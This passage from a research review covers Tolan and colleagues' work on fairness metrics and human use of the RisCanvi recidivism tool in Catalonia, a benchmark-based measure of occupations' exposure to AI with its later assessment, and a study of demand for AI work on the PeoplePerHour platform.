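Both Catalan studies reported only two or three of the many fairness measures, on the grounds that the others were highly correlated with them. Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) tested this more widely in *Addressing multiple metrics of group fairness in data-driven decision making*, calculating 13 metrics for each group in four datasets: the Catalan youth records, the COMPAS data, and credit records from Germany and from Taiwan.

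The metrics fell into two or three clusters, and two combined dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation between groups. This is partly because eight of the 13 metrics form four pairs in which one is 1 minus the other. The clusters were similar in the Catalan and COMPAS data, which both concern reoffending, but different in the German loan data. A short list of metrics chosen for criminal justice may therefore be unsuitable for lending. The combined dimensions have no meaning of their own, so Miron and colleagues advised using them together with the individual metrics.

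### People using an algorithm's advice

Tolan later moved from studying models that predict reoffending to studying the people who use them. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), which she wrote with Portela, Castillo and two others, tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the main risk tool in Catalan prisons for adults. The final version came out in June 2025.

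The study had 609 participants. The team recruited 541 through an online platform, and the other 68 were students or professionals in data science or in fields such as criminology and psychology, including people who worked with RisCanvi. Everyone judged the same 11 cases, which the researchers built by mixing the details of similar real prisoners. Participants saw 23 facts about each case and estimated the risk of violent reoffending. Most then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their own, while a control group did not see it.

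In the second round of the online experiment, advice raised participants' AUC from 0.58 to 0.67 when they saw the risk as a probability, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 when the scale showed risk relative to other prisoners. The students and professionals also improved, from an average AUC of 0.64 before seeing the advice to 0.71 after it. Practitioners and students from fields close to the prison system revised 37% of their predictions, compared with 13% for data scientists.

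The gain from 0.58 to 0.67 probably overstates the benefit of advice. The control group in that round reached 0.65 without advice, although it had only 17 members. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected advice may have put less effort into their first estimate. The algorithm alone scored 0.75 on the same cases, higher than the people it advised. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether advice narrowed or widened differences in errors between groups.

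Participants mostly wanted an expert to keep the final decision. Among those from fields close to the prison system, 48% preferred a system that suggests one answer, which the expert can replace, and 38% preferred one that offers several options for the expert to choose from. Most groups wanted less automation after the experiment than before.

The researchers also held discussions with 13 of the participants. Some professionals said they adjusted the ratings of individual factors until the final score matched their own view of the person. If this is common, a RisCanvi score is less independent of human judgement than it looks. Psychologists worried that judges might disregard their reports and rely on the score.

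### Catalan practice and the AI Act

That worry has some basis. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, cite reports that prosecutors in some cases used a high RisCanvi score to oppose parole even after prison staff had lowered it and given their reasons.

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 20 fixed and 23 changeable features, and staff consider the result when they advise on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. Machine learning for young offenders is still mainly a research subject, and in 2020 Miron's team knew of no such system in practical use. Argudo Palacios (2026) surveyed the subject in *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

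Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019. It missed 84% of those who reoffended within five years and went back to prison for it, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. They also cite a 2024 external audit that found a high false negative rate and a disparity in false positives between Spaniards and foreigners. The auditors themselves drew a milder conclusion, finding no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version of RisCanvi but more errors for foreigners in the shorter screening version.

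Singh and Castillo then built 78 simple models that were about equally accurate. At least two models disagreed about roughly 30% of the people released. To settle such disagreements, Singh and Castillo gave each person the lowest score from any model, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This reduced the false negative rate to 31% but raised the false positive rate to 28%. Among the people released in 2019, the new method missed about 290 fewer reoffenders and wrongly flagged about 300 more people. The overall share of correct predictions hardly changed, so whether the new method is better depends on the weight given to each kind of error.

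The largest gap in false positive rates between groups fell from 7.5 percentage points with RisCanvi to 0.5. Better prediction of reoffending therefore doesn't have to increase disparities, as it did in the juvenile data, if developers have more records and deliberately search for models with smaller gaps. But the gap was still 14 points in the training data, so the small gap in the test may be partly due to chance.

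The EU's AI Act classes assessing reoffending risk as a high-risk use of AI. When its duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to guard against biased feedback loops, evaluate their systems periodically, and show that they are accurate and robust. Evaluation requires current records of who reoffended, which Catalonia has not produced regularly. Staff determine who reoffended by applying complicated legal rules by hand, since a person may return to prison for a crime that predates their earlier sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice to write a program that applies these rules. It reproduced the official labels for people released from 2010 to 2015 and yielded a dataset 17 times as large as the one on which the current RisCanvi is based.

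## Linking AI research to the abilities that jobs require

In *Will this time be different?* (2018), Martens and Tolan reviewed economic research on AI's effect on employment, incomes and growth. New technology displaces workers from some tasks and makes them more productive in others, and since the industrial revolution the net effect on jobs and incomes has been positive. Economists had tested for displacement using data on robots, with mixed results. Unlike a robot, an algorithm can run in many places at once, and AI may also speed up innovation. Martens and Tolan thought these features might make AI different from earlier technology, but they found no empirical evidence yet that it was. The growth models they reviewed predicted anything from collapse to acceleration. Studies were more consistent on inequality, which automation tends to increase.

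Because there was so little data on AI at work, Tolan and her HUMAINT colleagues used data on AI research to study occupations. *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) refined it and ranked 119 occupations by their exposure to AI.

### Why abilities stand between tasks and benchmarks

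AI benchmarks rarely resemble tasks at work. Hardly any job involves playing the board game Go, for example, so matching benchmarks directly to tasks would leave out research on the game. But a program that plays Go well needs memory, learning and planning, which many jobs also require. Similarly, a machine that understands language could help with reading emails or advising customers even if nobody built it for either.

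Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had earlier scored tasks directly for their suitability for machine learning. One of their criteria was whether large digital datasets of inputs and outputs exist, or could exist, for the task. Tolan and colleagues objected that a task may acquire this property only once somebody considers using AI for it, whereas it requires certain abilities from the start.

The team compiled its list of 14 abilities from psychology, research on animal cognition, and AI. It left out very general traits, such as creativity, and very specific skills, such as driving. It kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

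| Used for dealing with | Abilities |
|---|---|
| People | Communication; emotion and self-control; social interaction; metacognition (judging one's own abilities and limits) |
| Ideas | Memory; attention and search; planning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation and learning; quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Things | Visual processing; auditory processing; sensorimotor interaction (sensing and handling objects); navigation |

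### What each occupation needs

The team took its data on work from two surveys of workers, the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, and from O*NET, an American database of occupations. It used these data to work out how intensively each occupation involves each of 59 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Six researchers then independently marked the abilities that each task absolutely requires. They discussed the results and repeated the exercise, which raised their average consensus from 81% to 88%. An ability counted as required if at least two of the six had marked it. By this rule, writing letters or emails requires comprehension and communication, resolving conflicts and negotiating requires seven abilities, and standing requires none.

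An ability marked by two of the six researchers therefore counted as much as one marked by all six. Quantitative reasoning, for instance, counted towards negotiating although only two had marked it. However, "absolutely requires" is a strict condition. Reading a manual did not count as needing visual processing, because a blind person can read one in Braille.

For each occupation, the team multiplied the intensity of every task by its 1 or 0 for each ability. It then sorted the tasks into 14 categories and averaged within each category, which the 2020 paper did not do. Without this step, persuasion would have counted several times, because the list includes "Persuasion", "Persuading or influencing people" and "Selling or Influencing Others". Finally, the team added up the category averages and scaled the totals so that each occupation's scores for the 14 abilities sum to 1.

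### From benchmarks to an exposure score

On the AI side, specialists marked which abilities each of 328 benchmarks requires. The team then measured research activity on each benchmark by counting the documents about it in AITopics, an archive of news, blog posts and papers kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A benchmark's intensity in a given year is its share of the documents counted for that year. The team did not use AI systems' results on the benchmarks because these have no common unit, as with points in a video game and the quality of a translation.

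The AI research intensity of ability j is then

a(j) = Σ r(j, b) · i(b), summed over all benchmarks b

where i(b) is the intensity of benchmark b. If b requires n abilities, r(j, b) is 1/n for each of them and 0 for the rest. The equation printed in the 2021 article leaves out i(b), but the article's text and charts use it, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues include it in their formula.

The exposure score of occupation o is

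E(o) = Σ w(o, j) · a(j), summed over the 14 abilities j

where w(o, j) is the occupation's scaled need for ability j. The team then converted the scores into percentiles, so they show only an occupation's rank among the 119.

In an invented example, visual processing has an intensity of 0.20 and sensorimotor interaction 0.05. A job that needs only visual processing scores 1 × 0.20 = 0.20. A job that needs both equally scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Tolan and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a person who screens offensive images online with a surgeon. Both depend on their eyes, but the surgeon also needs skilled hands, so progress in computer vision alone should affect the surgeon less.

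They describe the scaling as an allowance for the extra effort of combining abilities, but it makes that allowance only when the second ability attracts less research. If both abilities in the example had an intensity of 0.20, the job that needed both would also score 0.20, however hard they were to combine in one machine.

### Which occupations rank highest

Engineers, database specialists and software developers came out at the top. Doctors, teachers and office clerks ranked far above cleaners and waiters. To see how much depended on the annotators, the team recalculated the ranking with their vote counts lowered and raised by one standard deviation. These are the percentiles for some of the occupations:

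| Occupation | Main result | Lower vote counts | Higher vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and analysts | 98 | 99 | 88 |
| General office clerks | 80 | 86 | 66 |
| Train drivers and related workers | 72 | 97 | 25 |
| Medical doctors | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Primary and early childhood teachers | 71 | 70 | 73 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 23 | 30 | 30 |
| Hotel and restaurant managers | 12 | 8 | 62 |
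| Shop salespersons | 9 | 13 | 46 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The broad contrast between doctors and cleaners is stable, but some individual ranks are close to meaningless. Train drivers, for example, could rank near the top or in the bottom third, depending on how readily the annotators assigned abilities.

Exposure also rose with wages, which the team took from a 2014 survey of earnings in 12 EU countries. Some economists think computers mainly displaced workers in the middle of the wage scale, so AI may follow a different pattern. Income gaps could shrink if AI replaces highly paid workers and widen if it makes them more productive.

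Most exposure came through abilities that deal with ideas, especially comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation. Abilities that deal with people contributed little, although most jobs need them. Tolan and colleagues suggest that this could raise the wages of workers who have both kinds of ability. If AI makes analytical work cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and much of that work also involves dealing with people.

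But the small role of people abilities depends partly on which benchmarks exist. In an earlier version, *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2020), the team counted the benchmarks for each ability, dividing each benchmark equally among the abilities it requires. About 70% of the total went to ideas, 24% to things and 6% to people. Metacognition had no benchmarks, so it could not add to any occupation's exposure. The team acknowledged that suitable tests of social interaction may have been lacking.

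The contribution of abilities that deal with things is probably underestimated for a different reason. Visual processing was among the most active areas of AI research, but the annotators seldom assigned it to a task, and the list of tasks did not yet include navigation or interpreting sights and sounds. This may be why truck drivers rank so low.

### Exposure is not automation

A high score means an occupation relies on abilities that AI researchers are working on, not that machines will take over the work. Employers will replace workers only if the machine is cheaper, and they may have to reorganise the business first. Employment can even grow if lower costs increase demand for the product. Tolan and colleagues expected AI to assist people in exposed occupations more often than replace them, but they based this expectation on earlier technologies and did not test it.

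### How the team checked the score

Workplaces used too little AI for the team to compare the ranking with actual effects, so it compared its measures with other indicators. It first checked the AITopics counts against Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. More than 80% of the benchmarks had almost no searches, and without them the correlation rose to 0.68.

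Some of the AITopics counts still look wrong. Go accounts for 17% of the total on average, compared with 3% for ImageNet, the photo collection on which deep learning had its breakthrough. Go's share did not grow between 2008 and 2018, even though the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. DRIVE, a small set of retinal images, accounts for 5%. The counts probably include documents in which "go" and "drive" are ordinary words. Such errors inflate the intensity of the abilities these benchmarks require, and Google searches for the same words could have the same problem.

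The team also compared its ranking with three others. The correlation was 0.31 with the ranking by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 0.37 with one that Webb derived from the wording of patents, and 0.46 with one by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who also used benchmarks. All three correlations are statistically significant but modest, so an occupation's rank depends heavily on the method. None of the four rankings measured what happened to workers, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence of AI's effect on them.

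### What has happened since 2018

Tolan and colleagues base the score on the stated assumption that intense research soon leads to practical applications, but they concede that breakthroughs do not always come where most people are working. Their ranking uses research activity from 2018, before general-purpose language models. The team's 2022 extended abstract used the same figures, and there seems to be no published version with later data.

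Language models only partly support the assumption. Comprehension was already one of the most active research areas in 2018 and contributed a large part of the exposure, so the level of activity pointed in the right direction. But comprehension's share of research had declined slightly since 2008 while that of visual processing had grown, so anyone extrapolating from the trend would have expected AI to reach the workplace mainly through images.

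Working with abilities has held up better than counting research activity. Language models can help with many tasks they were not specifically designed for, which would have been hard to predict by matching AI applications directly to tasks.

Software development, which ranked near the top, is now one of the clearest cases of heavy AI use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates, from more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers, that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but raises output by only 3.6%. This fits the team's warning that exposure differs from automation, since AI can do a large part of a task without a comparable change in the worker's output.

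The link with wages also appears in other studies, at least those that predict exposure. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared several measures of predicted exposure and found that they converge in rating high-wage jobs as more exposed, but regarded the effects of generative AI on employment as unresolved.

In March 2026, ChannelLife Australia's *Anthropic unveils new metric to gauge AI job exposure* described "observed exposure", a measure of how often people actually use language models for the tasks in each occupation. Use was far below what the technology could in theory do, and unemployment had not measurably risen among workers in the most exposed occupations. This is only partly reassuring, because employers can also respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which need not raise unemployment among those who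 already have such jobs.

The finding about people abilities looks weakest today. Client information workers, who include call-centre staff, ranked at the 41st percentile, below blacksmiths and toolmakers at the 50th. Yet answering customers' questions is an obvious use for a language model. These workers ranked low because the study treated communication as an ability that AI researchers were largely neglecting, but progress in comprehension turned out to improve communication too.

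### Demand for AI work on an online platform

Tolan also studied the market for people who do AI work. In *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets*, Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues (2021) used records of 428,484 projects from PeoplePerHour, a British platform where employers post projects and freelancers bid for them. The records run from November 2014 to October 2016, and the team identified AI projects by keywords in their descriptions.

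Employers who wanted AI work posted 1.4% to 4.1% more projects than other employers, and AI projects attracted 1.6% to 6.8% fewer bids. Workers on AI projects earned about 3% more. All three results suggest that AI skills were scarce, though the pay gap was small for a field with a reputation for fierce competition over talent.

The study was mainly about market power and relied on an exogenous change in the platform's rules. Halfway through the period, the platform began requiring employers to say whether a project needed entry-level, intermediate or expert experience, which also signalled how much they were willing to pay.

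The elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly the supply of work responds to pay, was only 0.06 to 0.15. At the upper figure, a 10% rise in pay would increase supply by 1.5%. Employers have more power over pay when this elasticity is low, because they lose few workers by offering less. It fell further after the new rule, while the elasticity of labour demand rose slightly. Duch-Brown and colleagues concluded that a platform can shift the balance between employers and workers through the terms it sets. Because the rule applied to everyone at once, a simple comparison of the periods before and after it cannot fully separate its effect from other changes on the platform at the time.
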